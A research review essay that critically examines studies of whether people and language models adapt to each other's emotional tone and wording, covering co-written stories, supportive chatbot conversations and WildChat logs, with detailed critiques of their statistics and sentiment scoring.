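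Their supplementary analysis counts how often one partner's tone moved in the same direction as the other's. Models did so on 58.9% of turns and people on 49.2%, which looks like chance for people. But this count probably slightly understates how much people follow the model, for the same reason that the rubber-band effect appears. After an unusually dark passage, a writer's next one tends to be brighter whatever the model does. Because the model has just followed the writer down, the two then move in opposite directions, and the writer seems to have ignored the model. If writers' scores were pure noise and models followed them as closely as they did here, people would move in the same direction as the model only about 46% of the time.

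Models also wrote more positively than people, with an average score of 0.004 compared with −0.089. The difference of 0.093 is less than a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, and it depended heavily on the model.

| Model | Stories | Average valence of its passages | Average correlation with the writer's preceding passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 23 | 0.154 | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 0.085 | 0.301 |
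| Llama 3.3 | 26 | −0.015 | 0.255 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | −0.219 | 0.198 |

Claude's passages were darker than those of the average human writer. This is evidence against the idea that every model brightens the stories it helps write, but it doesn't prove that Claude darkened them, because the people who wrote with Claude may have started darker stories. The differences between models in following are not statistically significant (p = .754). With about 20 stories per model, each average correlation has a standard error of 0.08 or 0.09, so the study was too small to distinguish 0.18 from 0.30.

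### Pairs of people and pairs of models

Neither study could show whether the imbalance had anything to do with writing with a machine, because two people might be just as uneven, with one setting the mood and the other going along. In September 2026, Fundal and colleagues therefore published a comparison, *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, that adds 36 stories by pairs of people and 80 by pairs of models. The people were students at Aarhus, whom the platform paired anonymously, and each model wrote with a copy of itself. Everyone got the same instructions.

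The mixed pairs in this comparison come from the controlled study, although the researchers now count 97 stories with nine complete exchanges each, instead of 87 with ten. Within these pairs, the model again followed more closely than the person (p = .008). The difference between the two slopes, 0.143, is almost identical to the earlier 0.141, as expected when most of the stories are the same, so this is not a separate finding.

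| Pair | Stories | Baseline gap | Imbalance in following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model | 97 | 0.060 | 0.608 |
| Two people | 36 | 0.041 | 0.521 |
| Two copies of a model | 80 | 0.028 | 0.496 |

The baseline gaps are useful mainly for comparing the rows with each other. The individual scores the study lists vary so widely that chance alone would leave two equal partners more than 0.1 apart, so the gaps must be on a smaller scale than those scores. That also means they can't be compared with the 0.093 from the controlled study. Two copies of one model have no reason to differ in average tone, so their gap of 0.028 is a fair estimate of what chance produces between models. Two people differ more, partly because people have different tastes in stories.

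Average tone differs most between writing partners when one is a person and the other is a model. The researchers found a clearly larger gap in these mixed pairs than in the other two kinds of pair combined (p < .001). Judging from the reported confidence intervals, the gap is also reliably larger than the one between two people. This difference therefore seems to be a real but modest feature of writing with these models.

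The imbalance in following is much less certain. It was highest in mixed pairs, but not reliably higher than in the other two kinds of pair together (p = .106). Most of the measured imbalance is noise, since chance alone produces about 0.44 with ten exchanges and 0.48 with nine. Mixed stories were shorter, which explains nearly half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.521.

A signed difference avoids that problem. By this measure, the model followed more than the person did in mixed pairs (p = .012). The same test found no reliable difference between the first and second writer in pairs of people or pairs of models. This is some evidence that turn order doesn't explain the result, and it weakens the doubt that the museum simulation raised. But with only 36 pairs of people, the test had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in mixed pairs.

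Fundal and colleagues illustrate the pattern with passages that show how hard it is to tell who leads a story. In one example, the writer describes a hard winter and scarce food (−0.57). The model continues with suffering in other villages, but has the heroine set out for an ancient tree out of curiosity and compassion (−0.29). The writer completes the sentence with her plea for an early spring (+0.24), and the model then describes her heart as full of hope (+0.46). The researchers label the third passage as the writer's turn toward hope, which the model then follows. But the tone had already begun to rise in the second passage, when the model sent her to the tree, so one could just as well say that the writer took up the model's suggestion.

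A second example fits their reading better. The model has just described a village elder's ban on visiting the prairie and the severe punishment for breaking it (−0.90). The writer sends the heroine out of the village anyway, because she is curious and adventurous (+0.12), and the model goes along (+0.04). But heroines in stories of this kind typically disobey their elders, so the writer may have been following the model's cue.

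### Do people resist the model's tone?

The word "resist" would be accurate only if people turned against the model's tone, or at least followed it less closely than they would follow another person's. No study has found people turning against it. The September comparison has the data to show whether they follow it less closely, but its tests compare how uneven the pairs were, and two people who ignored each other would count as perfectly even. A direct test would compare how closely people followed a human partner with how closely they followed a model.

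Some evidence also suggests that people's tone moved. The September study lists the average valence of all passages written by pairs of people and by pairs of models. The figures below for mixed pairs come from Fundal and Bizzoni.

| | Writing with their own kind | Writing in a mixed pair | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.187 | −0.089 | +0.098 |
| Models | +0.116 | +0.004 | −0.112 |

People wrote more positively with a model than other people did with each other, and models wrote more negatively with a person than with a copy of themselves. The gap in tone between people and models was 0.30 when each wrote with their own kind and 0.09 when they wrote together, and each side accounted for about half of the change. Fundal and Bizzoni had similarly suggested that the difference in their study was small because each partner drew the other closer.

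Correlations within a story can't detect such a shift, because they measure whether a passage is more positive than usual for that writer in that story. If a model lifts the writer's tone evenly from beginning to end, the correlations don't change. In average tone, people adapted about as much as the models did.

This comparison is rough, and the researchers did not make it themselves. It assumes that both papers score individual passages on the same scale, which the similar spread of their scores suggests but doesn't prove. Different people wrote with human partners and with models, and they were not randomly assigned to one or the other. Some of the shift may also have come from the plot, because a writer continuing a cheerful scene will write at least one cheerful sentence. A study that randomly assigned people to a human or a model partner could resolve most of these problems.

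From one passage to the next, the models' tone tracked the writers' more closely than the writers' tracked the models'. This is a narrower claim than "humans resist", and it rests on a few models and one corpus of stories, with support from the museum. The difference may have little to do with emotion. People introduced more of the new material in these stories and the models mostly built on it, and a model that continues a person's story about a famine will sound gloomy whether or not it is responding to the gloomy tone.

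## Do people take on a chatbot's tone when they talk about painful experiences?

People who tell a chatbot about guilt or depression are usually writing about themselves, unlike the story writers. Heffner and colleagues studied such conversations and concluded that users gradually took on the chatbot's positive tone when they discussed painful topics, and that this left them happier. But the museum visitors showed no sign of following GPT-4o's tone.

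### Talking to GPT-4 and writing a journal

In the experiment, 334 Americans each had three conversations of four to six minutes with GPT-4 on randomly assigned topics. Some of the fourteen topics were pleasant, such as gratitude or a perfect day, and others were painful, such as guilt, depression or hurt feelings. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on nearly the same topics, spending at least a minute on each. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry. The conversations took place in December 2023 and January 2024, so the experiment tested an early generation of chatbots.

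GPT-4 had instructions, hidden from the participants, to be "an empathic and therapeutic chatbot", to help users explore their feelings more deeply, and to treat them as if they were confiding in a trusted therapist. It was not told to be cheerful, so its positive tone probably came from its training. But some of its mirroring may have come from the instruction to be empathic.

People who discussed a painful topic with a chatbot were happier afterwards than people who wrote about one in a journal, and the difference was larger for more painful topics. The researchers' regression adjusts for age, gender, education and depression. For a woman who is average in the other respects, it predicts a happiness of about 70 after either journaling or talking to the chatbot about gratitude. When the topic is hurt feelings, it predicts 42 after journaling and 60 after talking to the chatbot.

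The chatbot may not account for all of those 18 points. The researchers seem to have recruited the two groups separately, and the journal writers were younger (37 on average, against 45) and more often women. The adjustment accounts for these differences, but not for dropouts. The researchers excluded 48 of 382 chatbot users, against 7 of 200 journal writers, for not finishing or giving the same rating every time. People who disliked the chatbot conversations may have been more likely to quit.

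The timing of the happiness ratings is a bigger problem. Users' first messages to the chatbot were about as long and as negative as the journal entries. This suggests the groups started from a similar place, but it also means that journal writers rated their happiness after writing about as much as chatbot users wrote in their first message. Writing about something painful can lower people's mood at first. In *Effects of Reappraisal and Self-Compassion Expressive Writing on Emotion Regulation*, people felt worse right after a 15-minute writing exercise. Chatbot users could therefore report being happier than journal writers even if the chatbot did little to help them.

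### Did the chatbot influence its users?

The chatbot followed its users' tone but was more positive than they were in 90% of cases. When a user's tone was one point less positive on the 0-to-10 scale, the chatbot's was only 0.59 points less positive, so the gap was widest with the unhappiest users.

GPT-4 also did the scoring, which may have widened the gap if it rated its own routine sympathy as positive. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024) found that AI ratings of tone predicted changes in depression as well as human ratings did, but that study used only texts written by people.

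Heffner and colleagues ran a pair of cross-lagged regressions to test whether users followed the chatbot's tone in turn. Among users who had sounded equally positive, a chatbot message one point more positive was followed by a user message 0.35 points more positive, on average. The coefficient for the chatbot following the user was also 0.35. A chatbot with no influence on users could produce the same result, so these coefficients alone don't show mutual influence.

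Suppose each user has an underlying mood, with a correlation of 0.6 between one message and the next. The scoring method rates each message alone, so it measures this mood with a lot of error. The chatbot can use the whole conversation, so it detects the mood better, and its tone moves by 0.7 points for each point of mood. Nothing the chatbot writes affects the user. If the mood has a variance of 1 and the error variance is 0.7 in the users' scores and 0.3 in the chatbot's, the regressions give the results in the last column.

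| Coefficient | Heffner and colleagues | Invented chatbot without influence |
|---|---|---|
| User's tone, from the user's previous message | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| User's tone, from the chatbot's previous message | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Chatbot's tone, from the user's latest message | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot's tone, from the chatbot's previous message | 0.18 | 0.18 |

It is easy to reproduce four numbers with four adjustable quantities, so the match is not evidence that the real conversations worked this way. But none of the assumptions is far-fetched, and the regressions can't rule them out. If they hold, the reply would predict the user's next message only because it reflects a mood that the score didn't capture, as in the earlier sarcasm example.

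Pooling conversations is a problem here too. Heffner and colleagues used mixed-effects models, which can account for some people being more positive than others, but the same person may sound cheerful throughout one conversation and subdued throughout the next. The researchers also fitted the regressions to each topic separately, but this doesn't remove differences between users. Subtracting each speaker's average tone in each conversation would help, but with only about six messages per speaker, it would make tone look less persistent than it is.

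In the separate regressions, the chatbot's previous message accounted for 46.1% of the explained variation in users' tone on positive topics and 68.6% on negative ones. Heffner and colleagues conclude that chatbots have more impact on people who are discussing something painful. That may be true, but the explained variation may be a small part of the total. The chatbot's share could also be higher on negative topics because both speakers' tones rose during painful conversations, and two rising series predict each other even when neither affects the other.

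### Adopting the chatbot's tone, or drifting toward the middle

On painful topics, users' tone became more positive over the conversation (slope 0.94), and so did the chatbot's (slope 0.82). On pleasant topics, users' tone became less positive (slope −0.37) while the chatbot's stayed flat. The chatbot was usually more positive than the users, so if they had been adopting its tone, theirs should have risen or stayed the same on pleasant topics instead of moving away from the chatbot's.

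Drift toward the middle explains both results. For example, the opening question on depression was "Describe a situation where you felt very low or depressed." Users answering it start with the worst, so by the second or third message they have already described it. Similarly, someone who has just listed everything they are grateful for has little left to add in the same tone.

The chatbot's and users' tones also showed little convergence. Across all topics, the chatbot's tone rose by 1.39 points from the start of a conversation to the end, and users' tone rose by 1.05, so the gap between them widened by about a third of a point. Users' tone rose slightly faster than the chatbot's only on painful topics.

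The journal entries can't show how much more positive users would have become anyway, because they have no later turns. Conversations between people give some idea. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,478 conversations in which Black Americans texted about grief with trained volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American charity. A small language model labelled the emotion in each message. It rated 90.9% of the texters as negative at the start and 70.9% as positive at the end. The volunteers also sounded more positive than the texters, with 46.4% of their messages labelled "hopeful", against 12.6% of the texters'.

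Much of the texters' rise in positivity seems to come at the end of the conversation. A positive message followed 14.9% of negative ones, and a negative message followed 32.2% of positive ones. If these rates had held throughout, only about 31% of the conversations would have ended on a positive message. Some texters may have stopped because they felt better, and others may have ended by thanking the volunteer. Comparing a user's first message with their last, as Heffner and colleagues do for each topic, could therefore count a polite ending as an improvement in mood.

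*Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) found that users of a support bot moved toward a neutral tone, especially those who had started with more extreme emotions. The bot itself stayed neutral to slightly positive. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) studied exchanges with Comment Robert, a chatbot on the Chinese social network Weibo. Negative users often became more positive after its replies, but some cheerful users became angry or frustrated, perhaps because of what it had written.

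### Why would a change in tone make people happier?

Heffner and colleagues explain the gain in happiness with sentiment prediction errors, the differences between the tone people expect to express and the tone they do express. Asking people about their expectations would have interrupted the conversation, so the researchers assumed that people expected their first message to be neutral, which is 5 on the scale, and every later message to match the tone of the first. In this invented example, a user discusses something they feel guilty about.

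| Message | Tone | Expected tone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | +4 |

The model averages the middle errors, here +2, and gives the first, middle and last errors separate weights. With invented weights of 5, 1 and 3 and a starting value of 55, the predicted happiness is

55 + 5(−3) + 1(2) + 3(4) = 54

Someone who writes an equally gloomy journal entry has only the first error, so the prediction is 55 − 15 = 40. The model can therefore reproduce the advantage of conversation on painful topics. In the real data, the first and last errors mattered most. The model's typical error in predicting happiness was 23.1 points, slightly lower than the 24.2 points for a version that weighted all messages equally.

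The model can't show that expectations matter, though. If F is the tone of the first message, M the average tone of the middle ones and L the tone of the last, the prediction in the example is

55 + 5(F − 5) + (M − F) + 3(L − F) = 30 + F + M + 3L

The right-hand side contains only the tone of the messages, not expectations. The same rewriting works with any weights, so a plain regression on the three tones would fit exactly as well. This leaves a simpler finding, that people whose messages end more positively report being happier. It is still useful because it links the valence of a text to what its writer reports feeling.

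Even this link is weak. Across the pleasant topics, chatbot users were also somewhat happier than journal writers, although their messages became less positive during the conversation. They may have enjoyed the company or the attention, which they could do without adopting the chatbot's tone.

### Claude and other newer chatbots

The largest set of supportive conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 conversations from April 2025 in which people sought support such as personal advice, counselling or company. Where users had sent at least six messages, the researchers compared the tone of the first three with the last three. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*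 (2025), the most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

The rater was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. In a test with three categories, it correctly labeled 67.6% of tweets, close to the best published result of 73.4%. Its mistakes matter less in an average over thousands of conversations than they would in tracking one user from message to message.

Anthropic concludes that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns. But it did not measure the tone of Claude's messages, so its analysis can't show whether users followed that tone. The company also acknowledges that people may present a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. A small average rise in how positive users sound is therefore only weak reassurance. If people normally become more positive as they talk a problem through, a small rise could still appear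 with a chatbot that slightly reduced this improvement.

No one seems to have repeated Heffner and colleagues' turn-by-turn analysis with a model from 2025 or 2026. More recent experiments mostly measure how people feel after the conversation. In *AI as your ally*, 150 people vented both to a chatbot and in a journal, a week apart and in varying order. Venting to the chatbot reduced anger, frustration and fear more than journaling did, but people did not feel more supported. This is a better comparison than the one with separate groups, because each person did both.

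*Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026) describes an experiment with 279 people in which some were told they were venting to an AI and others that they were venting to a human, although an AI wrote all the replies. Stress fell by similar amounts in both groups. The experiment had no group that did not vent, so some of the relief may have come from bad moods easing on their own.

Talking to a chatbot about pleasant topics can also improve people's mood. In *Sharing Positive Personal Events with a Conversational Agent to Improve Immediate Mood*, Oe and Yamamoto (2026) had Japanese students tell an AI about good things in their lives for ten minutes. In two of three formats, their mood improved more than that of students who rested quietly. But *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found no difference in most emotional outcomes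 between repeated friendly chats with an AI and journaling. Self-esteem fell among the people who chatted and rose among those who journaled.

### Changing the chatbot's tone at random

Some experiments have varied the chatbot's manner. Chiang and colleagues describe one in which users of an empathetic chatbot wrote longer and more positive messages than users of a neutral one. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026), people talked to two versions of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 in random order. They wrote fewer negative messages to a relaxed version than to an anxious one. An extroverted version sounded much more positive than an introverted one, but users' tone did not reliably differ between the two. In a third experiment, with versions that matched or reversed the user's personality, users again sounded more positive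 with the more positive version.

A chatbot's manner can sometimes change how people write to it. But an anxious chatbot also talks about its worries, and the natural response is to talk about worries too. In supportive conversations, a reply's purpose may matter as much as its tone. Gong and colleagues found that messages from Crisis Text Line texters tended to become slightly more distressed after a volunteer asked a question, and less distressed after reassurance or a suggestion.

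A cleaner test would use the painful topics from Heffner and colleagues' study and randomly vary only the tone of the replies, by about two points on the 0-to-10 scale. If the coefficient of 0.35 reflects the tone's influence on users, their next messages should differ by 0.7 points on average. If it only reflects the mood users were already in, the messages should not differ. Assuming users' messages have a standard deviation of two points, about 130 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7.

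Another group could answer the same follow-up questions in writing without getting any replies. Unlike the original journal writers, this group would have later turns, which would show how much people's tone brightens just from continuing to describe what happened. The test would also be worth running on pleasant topics. If people do take on a chatbot's tone, those with the warmer chatbot should stay cheerful for longer.

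## Who adapts to whom in everyday ChatGPT conversations?

Outside experiments, people mostly ask chatbots for practical help. Several 2026 studies look for mutual adaptation in records of these conversations, and most of them use the same collection, WildChat.

### The WildChat conversations

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* collection by putting two chatbots on a public website, one running GPT-3.5-Turbo and one running GPT-4, and letting people use them free and without an account. In return, users agreed that the researchers could keep and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and the end of April 2024, this produced about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. GPT-3.5-Turbo handled 76% of the conversations and versions of GPT-4 handled the rest, so the data come from models that are now several generations old.

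A larger release, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, continues to the end of July 2025. More than half of its 4.7 million conversations are with GPT-4o, and almost a million are with GPT-4.1 mini. Some of the growth may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily activity late in the period. Its analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity".

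WildChat's users were not typical either. Ai2, the research institute that hosts the collection, warns that the website mainly attracted developers and other people connected to the IT sector. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, including fiction, and 7% with a request for code. About 59% of all conversations had only one message and one reply. The studies below use the longer conversations, because users must write again after a reply for researchers to see whether they follow the model's tone.

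Writing requests make emotional tone harder to study. If a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague, ChatGPT will write something sad whatever mood the user is in. A program that scores the conversation can't distinguish the letter's tone from the tone ChatGPT takes with the user.

### Small words and nouns

Blevins, whose measure of style coordination came up earlier, applied it to about 35,000 WildChat conversations of two to ten exchanges each, in eight languages. The score is how much more often a speaker uses a type of word right after their partner has used it. The table compares the English results with those from two collections of conversations between people.

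| Speaker | Function words (average) | Nouns | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.068 | 0.442 | 0.213 |
| ChatGPT's users | 0.035 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.005 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.022 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| People giving technical help | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.011 |

In English, the only language with a comparison to human pairs, ChatGPT's users scored about the same as people talking to people, except on negations, where they scored higher. Blevins concludes that people adapt their language to ChatGPT much as they do to other people. ChatGPT's average for function words was roughly twice its users', and it scored higher than they did in all eight languages, by 95% to 213%. Laboratory tests, such as those in *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), also examine how models adapt their style.

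These scores measure style, not emotion. "I love the plan" and "I hate the plan" contain the same function words, and a user in any mood could reply to either in a fully matching style. Negations don't measure negative feeling either, since "no problem" contains one.

The high noun score is probably largely because ChatGPT is answering the user's question. The nouns that Blevins tracked in English include "strategy", "company" and "customer", and ChatGPT can hardly write a strategy for a company without using the first two. The user's next message may be just "make it shorter", which contains no nouns.

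ChatGPT's longer messages again distort the comparison between the two sides. To see how much, it helps to write the coordination score as

(1 − P(a)) × [P(b|a) − P(b|not a)]

where P(a) is the share of the partner's messages that contain the type of word. The part in square brackets is how much more likely the speaker is to use it after a message that contains it than after one that doesn't. A partner who uses articles in nearly every message makes 1 − P(a) very small, which limits the speaker's score.

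As an invented example, suppose that 95% of ChatGPT's messages and 60% of users' messages contain an article. Blevins's article scores are 0.041 for ChatGPT and 0.028 for users. Dividing each by 1 − P(a), which is 0.4 for ChatGPT's score and 0.05 for users', gives about 0.10 and 0.56. The ranking can therefore reverse, with users seeming far more responsive than ChatGPT. I would not believe the 0.56 either, because a ChatGPT message without an article is probably code or a one-line answer, and the user's messages in those conversations are probably short too. Without an adjustment for length, Blevins's results are good evidence that each side's wording is related to the other's, but weak evidence that ChatGPT adapts twice as much as users do.

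### Does ChatGPT drift away from its users' tone?

Mitiaeva and Xiao are unusual in scoring the emotional tone of everyday ChatGPT conversations. They used 15,881 fairly long English conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,784 conversations in which two people discussed a topic after receiving background texts about it. They say the ChatGPT conversations come from the original WildChat collection of one million. But 43% of them are with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released after that collection ended, so at least these must come from the later WildChat release.

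ChatGPT used about 1.5 more emotional markers per 100 words than its users did. In conversations between two people, the difference was close to zero. Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret this as warmth that ChatGPT shows without much sensitivity to the other person. But their measure adds together positive words, negative words and swearing, so it would also count the language of a horror story as warmth. Many WildChat users want help with writing, so some of ChatGPT's emotional words must be in the voice of story characters or letter senders.

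Mitiaeva and Xiao also examined how the emotional similarity between users' messages and the replies changed over time. They measured similarity as 1 minus the difference between the two VADER scores and fitted a line to it for each conversation. Similarity fell in 57% of conversations and rose in 43% (Z = −21.06).

The fall is very unlikely to be a fluke (Z = −21), but it is small (r = −0.167). Z grows with the number of conversations, and r adjusts for this by dividing Z by the square root of that number. With 100 conversations, an effect of this size would have given a Z of −1.67, which is not statistically significant. A randomly chosen conversation is only slightly more likely than not to show the fall. Users' similarity to the preceding reply fell in 53% of conversations, a smaller effect (r = −0.067). In conversations between people, the first speaker's emotional similarity showed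 no clear fall.

Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that ChatGPT gives up emotional alignment, the most stable form of alignment between people. This seems to conflict with Blevins, who found that ChatGPT adapted strongly, with no consistent trend in its coordination over the conversation.

The two studies hardly disagree on function words. Mitiaeva and Xiao also measured these, by comparing how often each side used them, and found a very small fall for ChatGPT (r = −0.052) and none for users. They found larger falls in emotional tone and shared vocabulary, which Blevins did not track in the same way.

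The studies also differ in that Blevins measured responsiveness, while Mitiaeva and Xiao measured emotional similarity. If a user's tone darkens and ChatGPT's darkens only half as much, similarity can fall even though ChatGPT responds to every change.

Vocabulary also diverges in conversations between people. The second speaker's vocabulary moved away from the first speaker's in 60% of cases (r = −0.259), compared with 56% for ChatGPT's vocabulary (r = −0.130). Two people can stop repeating each other's words once they have established what they are talking about, and a user can do the same after explaining a task to ChatGPT.

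### Can VADER score a long reply?

The fall in emotional similarity may also come from the scoring. VADER combines its word ratings into a sum s, which it then turns into a score between −1 and +1. The formula appears in the source code of NLTK, a widely used toolkit for analysing text:

score = s / √(s² + 15)

A long message usually contains more emotional words than a short one, so its sum tends to be further from 0 and its score closer to −1 or +1. In the invented messages below, one word in twenty is positive and each positive word adds 2 to the sum.

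| Message | Words | Sum | VADER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's follow-up | 20 | 2 | 0.46 |
| User's opening request | 120 | 12 | 0.95 |
| Medium-length reply | 270 | 27 | 0.99 |
| Very long reply | 1,000 | 100 | 1.00 |

All four messages are equally positive per word. Suppose a user opens with the 120-word request and then sends only 20-word follow-ups, while every reply has 270 words. The first reply's similarity to the user's message is 1 − (0.99 − 0.95) = 0.96. Every later reply's similarity is 1 − (0.99 − 0.46) = 0.47. The user's similarity to the preceding reply is always 0.47, because the opening request has no reply before it.

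ChatGPT therefore appears to move away from the user's tone while the user does not move away from ChatGPT's, although neither has changed tone. The real result is similar, with a steeper fall for ChatGPT than for users. I assume that opening requests are longer than follow-ups, which seems likely when people paste in a text and then ask for changes. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the average user message had about 324 words, but half had 18 or fewer.

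The table also shows a general problem with measuring how ChatGPT aligns with its users. When every reply scores about +1, the difference between the two scores is 1 minus the user's score and the similarity is the user's score, so neither measure contains any information about ChatGPT.

Some long replies score well below +1 because they contain more negative words than positive ones, which makes the scores unstable. A reply whose word ratings sum to 10 scores 0.93, and adding ten words rated −2 lowers its score to −0.93. In a reply of several hundred words, one paragraph about side effects could add that many negative words.

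The length of the replies is unclear. Mitiaeva and Xiao list an average of 1,008 words after cleaning and 1,718 before, but Zhao and colleagues found an average of 441 tokens in the original collection, and Chen and colleagues found 355 for GPT-4o. Mitiaeva and Xiao's figure for conversations between people, 107 words, would also be very long for a chat message. I suspect these are counts of characters. At six characters per word, including the space, the averages before cleaning would be about 290 words for ChatGPT and 18 for people, which is much more plausible.

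The shorter length doesn't fix the measure, because a 270-word reply can already score 0.99. VADER's *About the Scoring* describes the score as a measure of sentiment "for a given sentence", and VADER's *Features and Updates* includes an example of how to break longer texts into sentences first. Messages between people are short and similar in length, so the problem affects them much less. Length alone could therefore produce some of the contrast between ChatGPT and human conversations.

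The vocabulary measure also depends on message length. It divides the number of different words that two messages share by the number that appear in either. If the user writes 15 different words and ChatGPT writes 150, the result can't exceed 0.10, even if ChatGPT uses every one of the user's words.

Mitiaeva and Xiao adjusted for message length in a regression that predicts overall similarity from features such as hedging, and none of the effects changed direction. They do not report the same check for the fall in emotional similarity, though it would be easy to do by scoring each sentence separately, averaging the scores within each message, and fitting the lines again. The similarity of the VADER scores does fall, but until this check is done, the fall may have nothing to do with emotional tone.

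### How much happens in the first reply?

Chen and colleagues studied 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges. They represented every message by how often it used ten types of function word, such as "I", "you", articles and hedges. They then asked how much more a message resembled the partner's preceding message than a random message from another conversation. Averaged over the conversation, this advantage was 0.068 for GPT-4o and 0.037 for users. (That 0.068 is also Blevins's figure for ChatGPT is a coincidence, since the two measures differ.)

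Most of GPT-4o's adaptation seemed to happen in its first reply, which had an advantage of 0.171. The advantage then dropped to a lower level and stayed there. Chen and colleagues left the first reply out of their main comparison because users have no equivalent. When they included it, GPT-4o's similarity to the user fell significantly over the conversation, but without it there was no trend. A similar effect could explain some of the fall that Mitiaeva and Xiao report, although their measure of overall similarity kept falling well after the start.

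The size of that first advantage is doubtful, though. GPT-4o's first reply always answers an opening message, but the random messages used for comparison came from any point in other conversations. Opening messages are more likely to contain full sentences than follow-ups such as "shorter please", so they would resemble almost any reply more closely. Comparing first replies only with other people's opening messages would show how much of the 0.171 comes from adapting to the particular user.

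Users changed more slowly. Their advantage grew by about 0.004 with each turn, and the growth came entirely from words like "I" and "you". Chen and colleagues suggest that users may gradually take on GPT-4o's way of presenting itself, in which "I" is fairly rare. But they also found that people say "I" less over the course of a telephone conversation, so the same change could happen without a chatbot's influence.

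That general decline can't be the whole explanation. If users were only moving toward the manner GPT-4o has in every conversation, they should also have come to resemble random GPT-4o messages more, but their average resemblance to those messages did not change. Something specific to each conversation must also be involved, which could be just the activity. Both sides say "I" and "you" a lot in role-play, and perhaps neither does in translation, so the partners' pronouns will match better as a conversation settles into either activity. The growth was indeed strongest in a mixed group that included role-play and translation, and absent in conversations about code.

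The growth is also fragile. It held up when the researchers drew different random messages for comparison, but it was no longer statistically significant when they started the analysis one turn later (p = .19). Users became more similar to GPT-4o in absolute terms in only 50.2% of conversations. The advice category, the most likely to involve personal feelings, had only 22 conversations, far too few to show how people adapt when they are upset.

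### Other collections and other models

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, which three Johns Hopkins University researchers presented in August 2026, is a larger study of 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong. The researchers found that people and AI converged in meaning in about 77% of cases and diverged in language in about 57%. They describe the adaptation as asymmetric and "AI-led". This probably means that the AI adapts more, although "led" could also mean that people follow it.

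The percentages are hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the criterion for convergence or the rate expected by chance. A reply on the right subject will usually be close in meaning to the question, so the 77% may mostly reflect that the AI answered what people asked.

The study may not be independent of the others, either. The abstract doesn't name a dataset, but mainland China and Hong Kong account for 14.6% of the IP addresses in the original WildChat collection. The same share of WildChat's conversations would be about 152,000, close to the study's 148,484. If the data come from WildChat, the study extends the earlier findings to more Chinese-language conversations with the same old models, and its agreement with the other studies is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

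*LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* (Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, 2025) also reports a split between meaning and style. Compared with people's answers, models' answers were closer to the questions in meaning but less close in style. This is compatible with ChatGPT's high coordination scores, because a model can use a few more negations whenever its user does and still write long, tidy paragraphs that few users would type.

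Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, used a separate collection called PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. They compared how often each side used words from more than 100 categories. Overall, the two sides became more similar as conversations went on, the opposite of what Mitiaeva and Xiao found in WildChat. But PRISM's conversations average only about three and a half exchanges, so they may be too short to show any later decline in similarity.

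Grammatical categories, such as pronouns and auxiliary verbs, made up a larger share of the word categories that Chang and Wang describe as converging than of those they describe as diverging. Psychological categories showed the opposite pattern, but their share differed by only about six percentage points, and they cover much more than emotion. "Diverging" here means that similarity grew more slowly than average, so two speakers could diverge while becoming more alike. The results are therefore weak evidence that models match grammar more easily than feeling.

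Across these collections, each side's wording is related to the other's, and most comparisons suggest that the model adapts more. In WildChat, the relation appears in eight languages and in both older and newer GPT models. It is uncertain how much more the model adapts, because models write longer messages and have to answer the user's question, and both inflate some of the scores.

Evidence about emotional tone in everyday use is much more limited. No one seems to have calculated how closely ChatGPT's valence follows its users' within each conversation, and vice versa, as Fundal and Bizzoni did for stories. WildChat is public, so researchers could do this now, but they would need to score sentences rather than whole messages and exclude requests for stories, letters and code, where the task determines the tone. The irregular activity reported in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* is another reason for caution,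 because Mitiaeva and Xiao included models released after August 2024, as did Chen and colleagues.

The newest model in these analyses is GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and it accounts for only 8.5% of Mitiaeva and Xiao's sample. WildChat also contains about 123,000 conversations with o1-preview and o1-mini, but none of the studies reports results for them. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The models OpenAI has released since GPT-4.1 mini remain untested in this way, as do all recent versions of Claude and Google's Gemini.

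## Do models match negative feelings as readily as positive ones?

A model can match some of a user's sadness and still sound more positive than the user. If a user writes that their dog has died, the model might reply, "That's heartbreaking, but he clearly had a good life with you." This is sadder than the model's usual tone but brighter than the user's, so researchers could count it as evidence of either mirroring or positivity bias.

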